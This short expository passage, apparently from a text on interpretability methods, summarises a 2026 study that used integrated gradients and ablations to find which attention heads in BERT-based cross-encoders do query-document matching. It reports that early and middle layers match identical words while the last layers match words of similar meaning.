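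Attention patterns are more useful once another method has found the important heads. In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) studied three models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Activation patching would have taken too much computation across all their models and datasets, so they used a form of integrated gradients to find the important components, and ablations to trace how information moves between the query and the document. The attention patterns of the high-scoring heads showed two stages of matching. Heads in the early and middle layers linked occurrences of the same word in the query and the document, while those in the last layers linked words with similar meanings in context.
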